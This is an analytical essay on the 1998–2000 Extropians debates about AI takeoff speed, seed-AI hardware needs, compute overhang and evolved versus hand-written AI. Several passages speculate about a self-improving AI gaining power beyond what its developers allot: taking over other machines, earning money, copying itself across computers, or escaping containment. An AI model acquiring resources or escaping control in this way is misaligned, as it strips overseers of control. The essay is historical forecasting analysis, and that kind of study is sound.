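Hanson had hoped that Vinge would settle how fast a transition his idea implied. In his replies to the comments, Vinge wrote that he hoped for a soft takeoff, which would be much safer, but expected the transition to be "superfast". He argued by analogy that computers would test designs faster than humans do, just as humans test them in their heads much faster than natural selection tests them in the real world. Hanson objected that growth had sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years although brains had not become any faster, and that growth had barely changed over the last century although computers had become vastly faster.

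In a message that Hanson forwarded on 16 September, Vinge divided the possible futures into a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff and no recognisable Singularity. He said that betting on them was foolish, then ranked specific versions from most to least likely:

1. A very hard takeoff in a system made of many small parts spread across a network.
2. No Singularity, because people never get beyond software engineering and can't manage the complexity of large programs.
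3. Intelligence amplification, in which computers strengthen human minds, tied with "Metaman", in which humanity and its machines come to act as one superorganism.

Vinge thought amplification might develop slowly and then become explosive, while Metaman would probably be a very gentle takeoff. So he ranked the most extreme outcome first, complete failure second, and the gentler routes after them.

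Vinge had described the failure in his reply to More, where he gave the name "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law" to a possible rule that software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of computer power would then add the same amount of effectiveness, so exponential progress in hardware would produce only steady progress in software. Vinge did not claim that the rule was true, but he suggested how to test it. If large systems remained products of conventional, predictable engineering, he would bet on the rule. If builders turned to unpredictable methods more like biology, the Singularity was probably coming, and in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described as animals. Language models fit the second description fairly well, since developers train them instead of writing out their behaviour, but they came later than he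 suggested.

None of this satisfied Hanson. "O.K. Uncle," he wrote, conceding that Vinge's idea was too loose for a focused discussion. He said Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" just that big changes would come with superhuman minds. Vinge also had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast this would happen but, according to Hanson, wasn't willing to elaborate on or defend them. Hanson said much the same about Drexler's views on nanotechnology.

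Yudkowsky had offered to defend the idea in Vinge's place, saying that Vinge was busy. He saw the Singularity as an event that happens to a civilisation, and thought it hardly mattered whose version they discussed. Hanson found Yudkowsky's analysis too opaque to stand in for Vinge's. On 17 September Hanson listed ten kinds of growth, including scientific progress, the growth of cities and the results of actual learning programs, and asked which ones Yudkowsky would accept as relevant. If he accepted none, Hanson asked him to state his theory concisely and say what evidence could support it.

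Yudkowsky accepted none. He did state the hypothesis that an intelligence around five times the human level would move very quickly to nanotechnology and then to billions of times human intelligence. But he wrote that only people with the technical knowledge could appreciate the reasons for believing it, and that his theory was "advanced enough to disprove, but not to prove". He thought the theory could expose flaws in other people's forecasts but not establish his own.

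He also maintained that many people who worked on the relevant technologies agreed with him. Hanson asked why, in that case, he could find no coherent analysis in favour of explosive growth that had passed editorial review. Peter McCluskey, another of the thirteen commenters, doubted that there were more than half a dozen such people. Hanson's complaint was fair, because a critic has nothing to check if no historical case counts as evidence and the theory can't prove anything. When Yudkowsky asked how much he had read of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, the long design document behind the argument, Hanson said he had read all of it.

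### Flat, steady or sharp

On 24 September Hanson tried to make the argument precise himself. He wrote P for power, O for optimisation (Yudkowsky's efficiency) and I for intelligence, with a dash for the rate at which each one grows. An AI could spend its time improving any of the three, and its success would depend on the current level of all of them:

- P′ = A(P, O, I)
- O′ = B(P, O, I)
- I′ = C(P, O, I)

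Yudkowsky agreed with this translation. He assumed that A would be zero until the AI could do better than human chip designers, so he kept power constant. To simplify, he kept optimisation constant too, which left only C. The first gain in intelligence is C at the starting level, the second is C at the level after the first gain, and so on. In practice, he pictured the AI working on its intelligence until it got stuck, then on optimisation until it got stuck there, and then switching back. He used the term "triple bottleneck" for the case where the AI was stuck on both and couldn't improve its chips either.

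In the message *AI big wins*, Yudkowsky claimed that any reasonable function of this kind gives a curve that is "either flat or sharp". This claim was central to his argument because it would rule out the slow climb that More and Hanson expected.

As mathematics it is false. Hanson pointed out that the result depends on the shape of C. If C is concave, meaning that each extra point of intelligence adds less to the rate of improvement than the last one did, growth is slower than exponential. If C is convex, so that each extra point adds more, growth is faster than exponential, though it may still be very slow for a long time. He asked why a strongly convex C was more realistic. The difference is easy to see for an AI that starts at level 1 and is improving by 0.1 a year:

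| Rate of improvement grows with | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The square root of intelligence (concave) | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 4 |
| Intelligence (a straight line) | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| Intelligence to the power 1.5 (convex) | 1.8 | 4 | 16 | infinite |

All three AIs improve themselves, and every gain helps to produce the next. Only the third has an explosion, and after five years it would be hard to distinguish from the others. Yudkowsky's own message contains a counterexample to "flat or sharp", because he describes ordinary technological progress as exponential, as in the middle row. He thought growth would be much more sharply convex once technology could raise intelligence, but he gave no measurements to support his particular curve.

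Yudkowsky argued that a trick for optimising code usually works only once, just as compressing a file repeatedly won't shrink it to a single byte. He therefore expected a small gain to lead to no further gains. A big gain would free up enough power for the AI to redesign itself, and the new design would bring another big gain. He counted slow, line-by-line improvement of the AI's code as one large jump spread over time.

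Hanson replied with a more detailed scenario, in which an AI has a list of ideas for improving itself and each one either fails or makes it 10% better. A better AI can test and carry out any given idea faster. But it tries the most promising ideas first, so over time it has to test more of them to find one that works. Hanson asked why the AI's ability should grow faster than the difficulty of its problems.

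He gave no numbers, but the answer is very sensitive to them. Suppose the first success takes a month and each one makes the AI 10% faster. If every success needs 5% more work than the one before, the first 50 take about 20 months, and the number of successes becomes infinite at 22 months. If each needs 10% more work, the first 50 take 50 months and the AI's speed grows exponentially. If each needs 15% more, the first 50 take 15 years, and each success takes longer than the one before.

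Yudkowsky replied, "Now _that's_ the kind of argument I wanted to hear!" He accepted Hanson's picture for an AI at one level of intelligence, and thought it matched how AM and EURISKO had started well and then run down. But he argued that after a big enough jump in intelligence, the smarter AI would come up with a new list. He compared this to climbing a ladder on which each rung lengthens the climber's arms. A climber who can't reach the next rung after a few tries probably never will, and hangs there until a human gives them a push.

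Yudkowsky argued that human societies progress more steadily than a seed AI would because they contain many kinds of people, and sooner or later a genius gets them past each obstacle. A seed AI would be more like a world in which every physicist was Newton. Physics there would advance as far as Newton could take it, then stop until every physicist became Einstein at once. Yudkowsky admitted that an AI didn't have to be so uniform. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, keeps an archive of different agents, and its gains neither stopped immediately nor accelerated sharply.

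Yudkowsky also thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if a jump looked slow and steady to people. Computers and brains differ so much that he expected a run to finish within hours or to need centuries. He saw one flaw in this argument himself, that programmers might only be able to work on systems that changed at a speed they could follow. Another flaw is that people tend to try something as soon as it is barely feasible, when it is still slow, and then speed it up gradually. If they do this with self-improving AI, a moderate speed would not be a coincidence.

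Hanson said on 28 September that they seemed to be going in circles. He agreed that a smarter AI could add new ideas to its list, but so could scientists, companies and whole economies, and this had rarely made their growth faster than exponential. He still held this view years later. According to notes of a conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2016), he said that economic models sometimes contain quantities that could in theory drive each other to explosive growth, but that this rarely happens in practice. He suspected that people from computer science found a hard takeoff more plausible than economists did because of what each group was used to seeing.

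## The 1999 estimates of the hardware a seed AI would need

The 1998 exchange left open how much computing power a seed AI would need to start. On 19 February 1999, Jeff Davis asked the Extropians whether anyone could build a self-enhancing AI with the hardware of the day, in *Is an SI possible with todays hardware?* (Davis, 1999). He set aside the software, the money, the electricity and the cooling. He worried about distance, because a computer spread over too large a space would waste time waiting for signals.

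"SI" stood for superintelligence, which Billy Brown, another member of the list, described as a mind running on hardware vastly more powerful than the brain. Davis wanted room for the seed AI and for what it would grow into, which he imagined as having a thousand times as many synapses as a brain, each firing a thousand times as fast, for a million times the processing. He pictured a disk, half hardware and half coolant passages, and asked whether it would be ten metres thick and a hundred across, or perhaps two hundred metres thick and five kilometres across.

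Distance is a modest problem. Bostrom assumed that each synapse carries 100 signals a second. At a thousand times that rate, a signal would pass every 10 microseconds. Light crosses the small disk in a third of a microsecond and the large one in about 17 microseconds.

### Brown's trillion neurons

Brown answered within hours. He started from the fastest neural-network machine he knew, Genobyte's CAM-Brain Machine, which used 72 reprogrammable chips to simulate 1,152 simplified neurons at 10 million steps a second. By switching rapidly between sets of neurons, it could simulate 37 million of them at roughly human speed. These figures are consistent, since 37 million neurons make about 32,000 sets of 1,152, which leaves each neuron about 310 steps a second.

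He then scaled the machine up:

| Step | Brown's total | Total from his own figures |
|---|---|---|
| One machine | 37 million neurons | 37 million |
| 100 linked cabinets, two machines in each | about 10^9 | 7.4 × 10^9 |
| Several such groups, with less traffic between them | ten times more | 7.4 × 10^10 |
| Hundreds of groups, each ten times larger | about 10^12 | at least 7.4 × 10^12 |

Brown rounded 7.4 billion down to one billion at the second step, so his final figure is about seven times too low by his own assumptions. This makes his estimate cautious, but the last step is much less certain than the arithmetic because it depended on a specialised network that he thought would take a couple of years to build.

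Brown put the cost at several billion dollars. A trillion neurons would take about 27,000 machines, so a budget of $5 billion would allow about $185,000 for each, including its share of the network. He didn't give the price of a machine, which makes the total hard to check.

The human brain has around 10^11 neurons, and Brown thought each probably did a lot more than a simplified one. He still called his trillion simplified neurons roughly equivalent to a brain, which is right if a real neuron does as much as about ten simplified ones, but he had no evidence for that ratio. A trillion simplified neurons at 310 steps a second come to about 3 × 10^14 steps a second, which is close to Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions a second for the brain, although the two methods were quite different. The estimates may be further apart than this, because each step may take several instructions.

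Davis's superintelligence would need a million times the hardware needed to match a human brain, which would cost several quadrillion dollars at Brown's prices. Brown concluded that such a superintelligence was well out of reach for this kind of machine and asked whether anyone saw another approach. But his estimate was for matching a brain, and a seed AI starts out less able than a human. It might need less hardware than matching a brain would, or much more if its code was bad.

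### A 30-megabyte seed

John Clark estimated the size of a seed AI from the human genome. He wrote that the genome has 6 billion base pairs, which at two bits each makes 1.5 gigabytes. He discarded 80% of that as junk, leaving 300 megabytes, and allowed a tenth of the remainder for intelligence. Clark said he had no idea what those 30 megabytes were, but he concluded that a seed that grew by interacting with the world, as a newborn baby does, should fit into that space. Modern hardware was therefore probably adequate, in his view.

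Curt Adams replied that DNA is a blueprint for the hardware that does the brain's computing and doesn't do the computing itself. He also thought that about half of our DNA was involved with the brain, which would raise the figure to 150 megabytes without affecting Clark's argument. More importantly, he said that people will have trouble judging a blueprint if they can't test it.

Adams was right. Clark had estimated the length of the program, which doesn't determine how fast a computer must be to run it or how long the program must run before it has learned anything. A newborn, for example, takes about twenty years to become a programmer.

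### Yudkowsky's dates

Yudkowsky also answered Davis on the first day. Taken literally, he wrote, the answer was yes. If he had all the hardware on the planet and enough time to write the software, he bet he could run something that would improve itself until it could invent new hardware, before it ran out of room. He then gave more realistic dates for three kinds of computer:

- A single supercomputer could run a seed AI in 2020 at the earliest.
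- A Beowulf cluster, a group of ordinary computers linked so that they work as one, could do it in 2010.
- A "super-Beowulf", which would join a substantial part of the Internet into one parallel computer, could do it immediately if the software existed.

The cluster comes ten years before the supercomputer, which looks odd. Yudkowsky presumably meant a cluster with far more processors than any supercomputer, but he didn't say how many.

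Yudkowsky gave no figure for operations per second either, but the 2020 date fits the 10^17 operations per second he had assumed for the brain in 1996, because Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach that speed between 2015 and 2024. On Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed, supercomputers would match it by 2008 at the latest. So Yudkowsky was assuming either that the brain was much more powerful than Moravec thought or that a seed AI would be much less efficient than a brain.

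He expected the super-Beowulf to take far less programming than the AI itself. It would work only if the early AI could already write distributed software better than people can. He found this fairly plausible, since people have no intuitions about programs that run in thousands of places at once. In August, Paul Hughes went further, arguing that anyone who found a clever enough way to combine the Internet's computers would always have more computing power than a government could gather in one place.

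Both of them underestimated the communication problem Davis had originally raised. Each of Brown's machines had to exchange 400 megabytes a second with its neighbours. A 56k modem, the usual home connection in 1999, carried about 7,000 bytes a second, nearly 60,000 times less. The Internet could help with problems that split into independent pieces, but not with running a mind whose parts constantly exchange signals. When companies later built very large AI systems, they mostly put the chips together in data centres.

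### A hundred brains or a tenth of one

A seed AI has more room to improve on fixed hardware if it uses that hardware inefficiently at first. Yudkowsky's two cases from 1998 give the range, from a crude AI that needs a hundred times the brain's computing power to an efficient one that needs a tenth of it.

Yudkowsky imagined the crude AI as an awkward imitation of the brain that used 10% of the Internet in about 2018 and still ran very slowly. The efficient AI might run on the Internet of 1998, or on a single supercomputer twenty years later.

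The cases lead to such different takeoffs because the AIs have different amounts of room to improve their code. If E₀ is the efficiency of an AI's first code and E₁ is the efficiency of the best code it could write, then rewriting the code on the same hardware multiplies the AI's effective computing power by at most E₁/E₀. For the crude AI this ratio is at least 100, since the brain is already a hundred times as efficient. The efficient AI already uses its hardware ten times as well as a brain does, and there is no proof that it could do better, so its ratio may be close to 1.

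| | Crude seed AI | Efficient seed AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware at the start | 100 brains' worth | A tenth of a brain's worth |
| Known room for better code | At least 100 times | Possibly none |
| What it must wait for | Its own rewriting | Faster computers |
| Yudkowsky's forecast | Goes "all the way" | May stall for years, ten at most |

If computers double in power every eighteen months, a hundredfold gain takes ten years. The crude AI could get the same gain without new hardware, as fast as it could rewrite its code, provided it didn't hit a bottleneck.

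The efficient AI would have to wait for chip makers to produce faster hardware. Yudkowsky allowed for two or three doublings, which would take three to four and a half years at eighteen months each. By then the AI would have four to eight times its original computing power, still less than that of one brain. After ten years, his upper limit, it would have the power of about ten brains.

In his February reply to Davis, Yudkowsky defined levels of mind by processing power. A "transhuman" had two or four times as much as a human, or was substantially smarter without being hugely faster. A superintelligence had a hundred or a thousand times as much and ran thousands or millions of times faster than a person. On this scale, the crude AI would reach the lower end of superintelligence once its code was as efficient as a brain. But a hundred times as much effective power doesn't make an AI a hundred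 times as intelligent, and Yudkowsky had no measurements of how ability grows with power.

### Davis's limit on the jump

Davis returned to the subject in August 1999, in an argument with Yudkowsky about whether a government could keep a self-improving AI under control. Davis expected a cautious official project, with layers of containment and a gradual "waking up". Yudkowsky replied that runaway self-improvement was "a technical artifact, not a social one", so caution wouldn't stop it.

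Davis replied on 7 August that the hardware would limit the AI's self-improvement. The first version would run on the smallest computer that could support it, and its successors would have no larger one. Going from very inefficient code to nearly perfect code might produce a substantial jump, he wrote, but "how can it be unbounded?" Developers could therefore test different seed programs on different amounts of hardware to learn how large a jump to expect, and add more hardware only after the AI had behaved well.

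Yudkowsky replied the same day that an early seed AI would be "so massively inefficient" that the same hardware should easily support transhuman intelligence once something almost that intelligent was writing the code. He didn't know whether the hardware would be enough for superintelligence.

Davis and Yudkowsky disagreed less than they seemed to. Davis had pointed out that E₁/E₀ is finite, and in his reply Yudkowsky agreed that this is true of a fixed computer. He argued that the limit lies above human level, where it would do little to reassure people, but neither of them had any way to measure the limit.

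For Davis's limit to hold, developers must also start on the smallest adequate computer, and the AI must be unable to get more computing power. The first condition fails if the software is late. If adequate hardware becomes affordable ten years before anyone works out how to write the program, then at eighteen months per doubling, developers could run the first version on a hundred times the minimum computing power for the same price. The second condition fails if the AI can earn money, take over other machines or design better chips. Yudkowsky's answer in February had relied on the AI inventing new hardware.

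Yudkowsky also rejected the plan to experiment. He doubted that anyone would run many seed AIs, because the last ones before success would be too expensive. He was wrong about that, since AI developers run experiments at many sizes to learn what a larger model will be able to do. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic, the AI company where he is chief science officer, can forecast a model's strength from its pretraining loss, a measure of how well the raw model predicts text. This is close to what Davis wanted, but the forecasts cover what happens when people train a bigger model, not how far an AI could get by rewriting itself.

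### The name "hardware overhang"

The idea behind Yudkowsky's reply later went by several names, including "computing overhang". LessWrong's *Computing Overhang*, an encyclopedia entry that the site's users were editing by October 2012, applies the term to new algorithms that can use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones. The entry adds that an AI using such algorithms might need only a small fraction of the available hardware, and could then copy itself onto countless other computers. Yudkowsky had made almost exactly the first of these two claims to Davis.

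*Hardware overhang* (2018), from the AI forecasting research project AI Impacts, defines an overhang as a situation in which there is already enough hardware to run many powerful AIs by the time someone writes the software. The first such AI would then quickly be copied many times. If the software arrived while the hardware was still expensive, the first powerful AIs would stay rare.

Yudkowsky's crude AI could move from one case to the other. At first it would need a hundred brains' worth of hardware, so it would probably be expensive and rare. If it then learned to use that hardware as efficiently as a brain does, the same machine could run a hundred AIs as capable as the original. The overhang would then result from the AI's improvements to itself rather than from a long delay in developing the software.

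Later writers used the term so loosely that *Taboo “compute overhang”* recommends avoiding it, or at least defining it every time. Its author asked some friends what it meant and got different answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists, which the post rejects as not a useful concept. It suggests instead that there is an overhang to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. This differs substantially from the 1999 debate, when people were mostly asking how much computing power it takes to run an AI rather than train one.

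### Running an AI and training one

Yudkowsky came closest of anyone in these threads to making that distinction, in a short message in December 1999 about Blue Gene, a supercomputer IBM was planning. He thought any half-decent seed AI should be able to adapt its software to such a machine. The real problem, in his view, would come if programmers needed hardware like that to get the seed to the stage of rewriting its own low-level code, and it would be worse still if they needed it to develop the seed's architecture. Adams made a related point about testing the blueprint, as did Clark about a newborn having to grow up before it is any use. But none of them estimated how much computing this development would take.

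Training today's language models takes an enormous amount of computation. Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. At Moravec's estimate of 10^14 operations a second, a brain would need about 32,000 years to perform 10^26 operations.

The next day, backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as writing code. Many of the models used considerably less than 10^26. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more.

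People don't study for 32,000 years, so it is worth comparing the same number with twenty years of growing up. The answer depends on which estimate of the brain one accepts:

| Brain's operations per second | Time for one brain to do 10^26 | Compared with 20 years of learning |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (bottom of Carlsmith's range) | 320,000 years | 16,000 times as much |
| 10^14 (Moravec) | 32,000 years | 1,600 times |
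| 10^15 (probably enough, according to Carlsmith) | 3,200 years | 160 times |
| 10^17 (top of Carlsmith's range) | 32 years | 1.6 times |

By most of these figures, training methods are still far less efficient than a child's learning, which suggests that they could improve a lot. The comparison is rough, since evolution gave the child a head start and a language model ends up knowing far more facts than any person.

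Running a model takes much less computation. Nesov guessed that some of Anthropic's Opus models have about 450 billion active parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model uses to process each token (a word or part of one). Each token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, or about 10^12 in all. At 100 tokens a second, this comes to about 10^14 operations a second, the same as Moravec's estimate for the brain.

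If Nesov's guess is about right, the answer to Davis's question is that ASCI Red could have run such a model, assuming it had enough memory to hold it, but could not feasibly have trained it. At its 1998 speed of 1.3 × 10^12 operations a second, it could have produced one or two tokens a second. A training run of 10^26 operations would have taken it more than two million years. Even Fugaku, the leading supercomputer of 2020, would have needed about eight years at the speed it reached on the standard test.

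If the seed AI is a language model, Yudkowsky's 2020 supercomputer is much more than it needs to run once trained, but too slow to be practical for training it. Nobody ran a seed AI on a cluster in 2010, his earlier date, but nobody had the software either, so this is little evidence about how much hardware a seed AI needs.

The amount of computation training takes also weakens Davis's limit, which neither he nor Yudkowsky mentioned. To finish a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days, a developer needs hardware that does about 1.2 × 10^19 operations a second. Afterwards, the same hardware could in principle run more than 100,000 copies of a model that needs 10^14 operations a second. Developers who train their own AI therefore need far more hardware than the smallest computer that will run it, so they have an overhang in AI Impacts' sense from the first day. They could still give the finished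 AI only a small part of the hardware, as Davis recommended, but they would have to choose to leave the rest idle or use it for something else.

AI budgets have also grown. Brown's several billion dollars would have been an extraordinary sum for an AI project in 1999. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a data note from the research group Epoch AI, that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. It spent $433 million in all of 2023.

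### How inefficient the early code was

There is now some evidence about Yudkowsky's other claim, that early AI code would waste most of its hardware. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet greatly improved on earlier programs at recognising objects in photographs. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that by 2019 it took 44 times fewer operations to train a network to the same standard. Over those seven years, Moore's law at its original rate would have made hardware only 11 times as efficient. Multiplied together, the two gains would have cut the cost of the same result almost 500-fold.

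Language models have probably improved faster. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from 38 tests into a single scale of capability and fitted a simple equation to them:

C = k × log F + b

C is a model's capability and F is the number of operations used to train it. The constant k measures how much extra training helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. To find k, Ho and colleagues compared small and large models that Meta had trained in the same way, which gave an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With natural logarithms, the training needed for a fixed level of capability therefore fell each year by a factor of:

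e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

This figure is very uncertain because it depends so heavily on k. Ho and colleagues had enough data for only three families of Meta's models, which gave central estimates of 4, 5 and 20 times a year. Including statistical error, the range was 1 to 50. The researchers were most suspicious of the family that gave the highest estimate.

If efficiency improves sixfold each year, researchers achieve Yudkowsky's hundredfold improvement in about two and a half years. At the slower rate for image recognition, it takes eight or nine years. At either rate, he was right that the first working versions would be massively inefficient, and a factor of a hundred was not excessive. Kaplan, too, credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in what models can do.

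So far, however, the improvement has come over years, and developers have used each gain to build more capable models. The crude AI imagined in 1998 was supposed to find the whole hundredfold improvement by itself, all at once. Ho and colleagues' measurements show how much room for improvement there was, but not how quickly an AI would use it.

Unlike Yudkowsky's seed AI, a language model would also have to train itself further or train a successor. Most of its ability is in its parameters, so it can't become much more intelligent just by improving the program that runs them. Suppose a model that took 100 days to train discovers a training method 100 times as efficient. On the same hardware, it could train another model as good as itself in one day, or spend the full 100 days training a much better one. Even a very large overhang would therefore take days or months to use. That is still a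 hard takeoff, but slower than one in which an AI could improve by rewriting its own code.

Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods help equally at every scale, but had too little data to check. They noted that efficiency might improve faster for runs of 10^25 operations than for runs of 10^21. If so, an AI on a small computer would have less room to improve than the same AI in a data centre, and Davis's plan to start with little hardware and add more slowly would work better than Yudkowsky allowed.

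## Leitl's case for evolved AI over hand-written AI

When Yudkowsky gave dates for a seed AI, he assumed that people would write the program. Eugene Leitl, who posted from a University of Munich address, thought nobody could. In September 1999 he told the Extropians that "human-coded AI will never become relevant". In his view, people could set up the starting conditions, but the intelligence would have to evolve inside a computer.

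Leitl argued mainly that evolution is the only general method known to work. It had produced humans, and in May 2000 he wrote that nobody had any idea how to write an equally general method by hand. He also had a low opinion of programmers' progress, complaining that his Linux PC responded more slowly than the computers he had owned in the 1980s.

Hal Finney, another list member, argued that self-improvement couldn't take off until people had built a superhuman intelligence on their own, and that people were evidently not clever enough to do it quickly. Leitl replied that co-evolution is "dirt stupid, yet it came up with us". This answers Finney well, because it shows that a process can produce something far more intelligent than itself. But evolution had a whole planet and hundreds of millions of years, so its success doesn't show that the method would work on a computer people could afford.

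### How to evolve a circuit

A genetic algorithm imitates natural selection. It starts with a population of random candidates, each written as a string of bits, and scores every one on a test. It then breeds the next generation from the better candidates by mixing their strings and flipping a few bits at random. Evolvable hardware does this with real electronics, usually on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic cells can be rewired by loading a new string of bits.

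*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the first circuit evolved directly on such a chip. Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, wanted the circuit to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It could use 100 cells but no clock. A signal passes through a cell in a few nanoseconds, so the circuit had to distinguish periods about 100,000 times longer.

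Thompson started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. A computer loaded each string onto the chip, played it ten half-second bursts of sound and measured the output. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The other 49 came from parents chosen by rank, with an average of 2.7 random changes each. No string in the first generation could do the task. After 220 generations the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output, and by about generation 4,100 it worked perfectly.

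Almost all the time went on testing:

50 circuits × 5,000 generations × 5 seconds = 1,250,000 seconds, or about 14 days

The experiment took two to three weeks. It tested 250,000 circuits out of roughly 10^542 possible strings, so the search was vastly better than picking strings at random. But five seconds is too short to test what a candidate mind can do. If each test took a day on hardware as powerful as a brain, 250,000 tests would take 685 years, or one year on 685 such machines. Evolving a mind would presumably also take far more tests than evolving a tone detector.

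Leitl had claimed in July 1998 that evolvable hardware removes the human programmer as a bottleneck. He said a person only has to define fitness, which "can be as informal as saying 'I want a filet ...". But Thompson's earlier attempts failed because the score measured only whether the output was above or below the chip's threshold for a logical 1, so slight improvements did not raise it. He had to devise a score that rewarded them, and nobody knew how to write such a score for general intelligence.

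Leitl also expected evolved circuits to be compact, opaque and robust. Thompson's circuit was compact and opaque. According to Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits*, it used only 37 of its 100 cells. Five of those had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit failed if any of the five was disabled. It was not robust, because it didn't work reliably on other chips of the same type.

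### Searching now, scaling up later

Leitl gave his fullest plan in October 2000. He saw two bottlenecks: hardware with enough speed and memory, and a way to program it to behave intelligently. He proposed to tackle them in two stages.

The first stage would use existing computers to look for a way to program such hardware. Each evolving creature would have fixed inputs for its senses and fixed outputs for its movements. A growing network of automata, simple units that each store some information and affect the units they are connected to, would link the inputs to the outputs. The creature's genome would contain rules for how the units behave and how the network first grows, much as DNA does for a brain. This would leave far fewer bits to search than listing every connection. Neuroscience and artificial life, the study of simulated evolving organisms, would narrow the search further.

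The genome would also control how it mutated. Leitl thought this was essential, because a random change to a computer program usually makes it crash. In his May 2000 post, he suggested starting with a population of small programs that only modified other programs, including each other. They would run inside a simulated computer, which would discard any that used forbidden memory or ran for too long. The survivors would gradually get better at making changes that didn't break the programs they modified. Leitl wanted to develop this skill through blind search, whereas EURISKO was meant to learn it by reasoning about its failures.

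In the second stage, the evolved entities would themselves look for the best combination of hardware and software. Leitl expected strong positive feedback at this stage and wrote that it should be done "very, very carefully".

His hardware plans started with something cheap. Leitl (1999), in *COMP*, had recommended digital signal processors, chips that could each do up to 600 million arithmetic operations a second and would soon cost $10 in bulk. On paper, $10,000 worth would have almost half the measured speed of ASCI Red. The number of automata, or cells, would then grow with each new technology:

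| Hardware | Cells, by Leitl's estimate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 linked signal processors | about a billion, updated 100 times a second |
| One custom silicon wafer, 30 cm across | almost a billion, updated up to 100 billion times a second if it could be cooled |
| A molecular layer of the same area | about 100 billion |
| A sugar cube of molecular circuitry | about a trillion |

Leitl thought that Hugo de Garis, who was evolving circuits to control a small robot on the CAM-Brain Machine, had far too little hardware and should have bought 10,000 to 100,000 signal processors instead. A set of 100,000 would have cost about $1 million and reached 6 × 10^13 operations a second, more than half of Moravec's estimate for the brain. But each chip had only half a megabyte of memory, and breeding thousands of brain-sized creatures would take far more computing power than running one.

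### Why artificial evolution kept stalling

As of 2001, evolutionary algorithms, like EURISKO, made progress at first and then stopped improving. Anders Sandberg thought they were excellent for specialised parts but poor at vague or complex problems, and he thought fitting the parts together was harder than evolving them. He had tried evolving mutation functions and found it very difficult, because which function works well depends on the problem. He had also seen no evidence that a lot more computing power would by itself produce more intelligent behaviour.

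Leitl replied that nobody had yet tried real evolution. Researchers used tiny populations and few generations because their hardware was poor. They also fixed the mutation rule in advance, whereas in nature the rule itself had improved through evolution. An animal's genome is organised so that a mutation can move a limb to another part of the body without turning it into a random mass of tissue. Leitl believed that artificial evolution would have to acquire this kind of organisation before it could scale, and that this might take several decades.

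Leitl called this pure speculation, and it made his case harder to test, since he could always blame a failure on too little hardware or the wrong mutation rule. It also contradicted his 1999 claim that starting conditions wouldn't affect the final result. He now agreed with Sandberg that no amount of computing power would help if the initial parameters were wrong, which leaves a good deal of work for human designers.

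### Yudkowsky's reply

In a late 1998 reply to Leitl, Yudkowsky agreed that human programs are fragile, but attributed this to the limits of human programmers. He argued that they think slowly and can attend to only one thing at a time, so they build long chains in which any broken link stops everything, and that a seed AI wouldn't have these limits. He described evolution as the best way to do something *without* intelligence, and thought a superintelligence could easily outdo it.

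He admired what genetic programming produced and compared it to an arch of tightly packed wood splinters, with every section much stronger than the Lego-like structures people build. But the arch was upside-down, because evolution improves each part in place and has no way to detect that the whole design should be turned over.

Damien Sullivan later used chess to make a similar point about foresight. A child who doesn't know the rules may try to move anywhere, a chess program considers only legal moves, and a grandmaster considers only good ones. Leitl answered that he had no idea what grandmasters consider and would like to see a brain scan of one playing. He suspected that much of human thought was a kind of evolution.

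Yudkowsky planned to use evolution inside a seed AI, for small processes that could have a large breeding population, but not to breed whole AIs. In his September 1998 exchange with Hanson, he said he didn't think it plausible that anyone would have the computing power for a thousand evolving seed AIs before there was enough to build one that could enhance itself.

If each AI needs the same computing power, running a thousand candidates at once takes ten more doublings of hardware, or fifteen years at eighteen months per doubling. The candidates could take turns on one machine, but at a day per test, a single generation would take almost three years. The argument fails, however, if nobody can write the self-enhancing AI, because then it doesn't matter that the hardware for it arrives first.

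### What the method changes

The choice between writing and evolving an AI affects the answers to all three of the main questions in these debates.

| | Written by hand | Evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Enough to run one AI | Enough to test a great many |
| People | A few exceptional programmers | Fewer programmers, but a large budget for machines |
| Speed after it works | Fast if the AI understands its own code | Depends on whether it can improve a design nobody understands |

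Leitl wanted to keep the number of human experts "as close to zero as it is possible" because they take decades and a lot of money to train. He thought a small team could still do the work, but only if it had a great deal of hardware. In October 2000 he joked that Yudkowsky would stay below his radar until Yudkowsky acquired much more powerful machines and tried to breed a superintelligence on them.

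Leitl didn't want anyone to build an evolved superintelligence. He expected it to be extremely dangerous and supported restrictions on the research. Governments could enforce these by watching for large collections of machines if the hardware matters most, but they would have to watch every programmer if a clever program is enough.

Billy Brown thought the speed of takeoff depended on whether an AI could understand itself. In a passage that Leitl quoted in September 1999, Brown argued that if intelligence needs structures people can't understand, AI would improve at a modest rate and enhanced humans could keep up. If ordinary programming could produce intelligence, an AI could understand its own workings and improve very quickly. Brown thought the slower outcome somewhat more likely.

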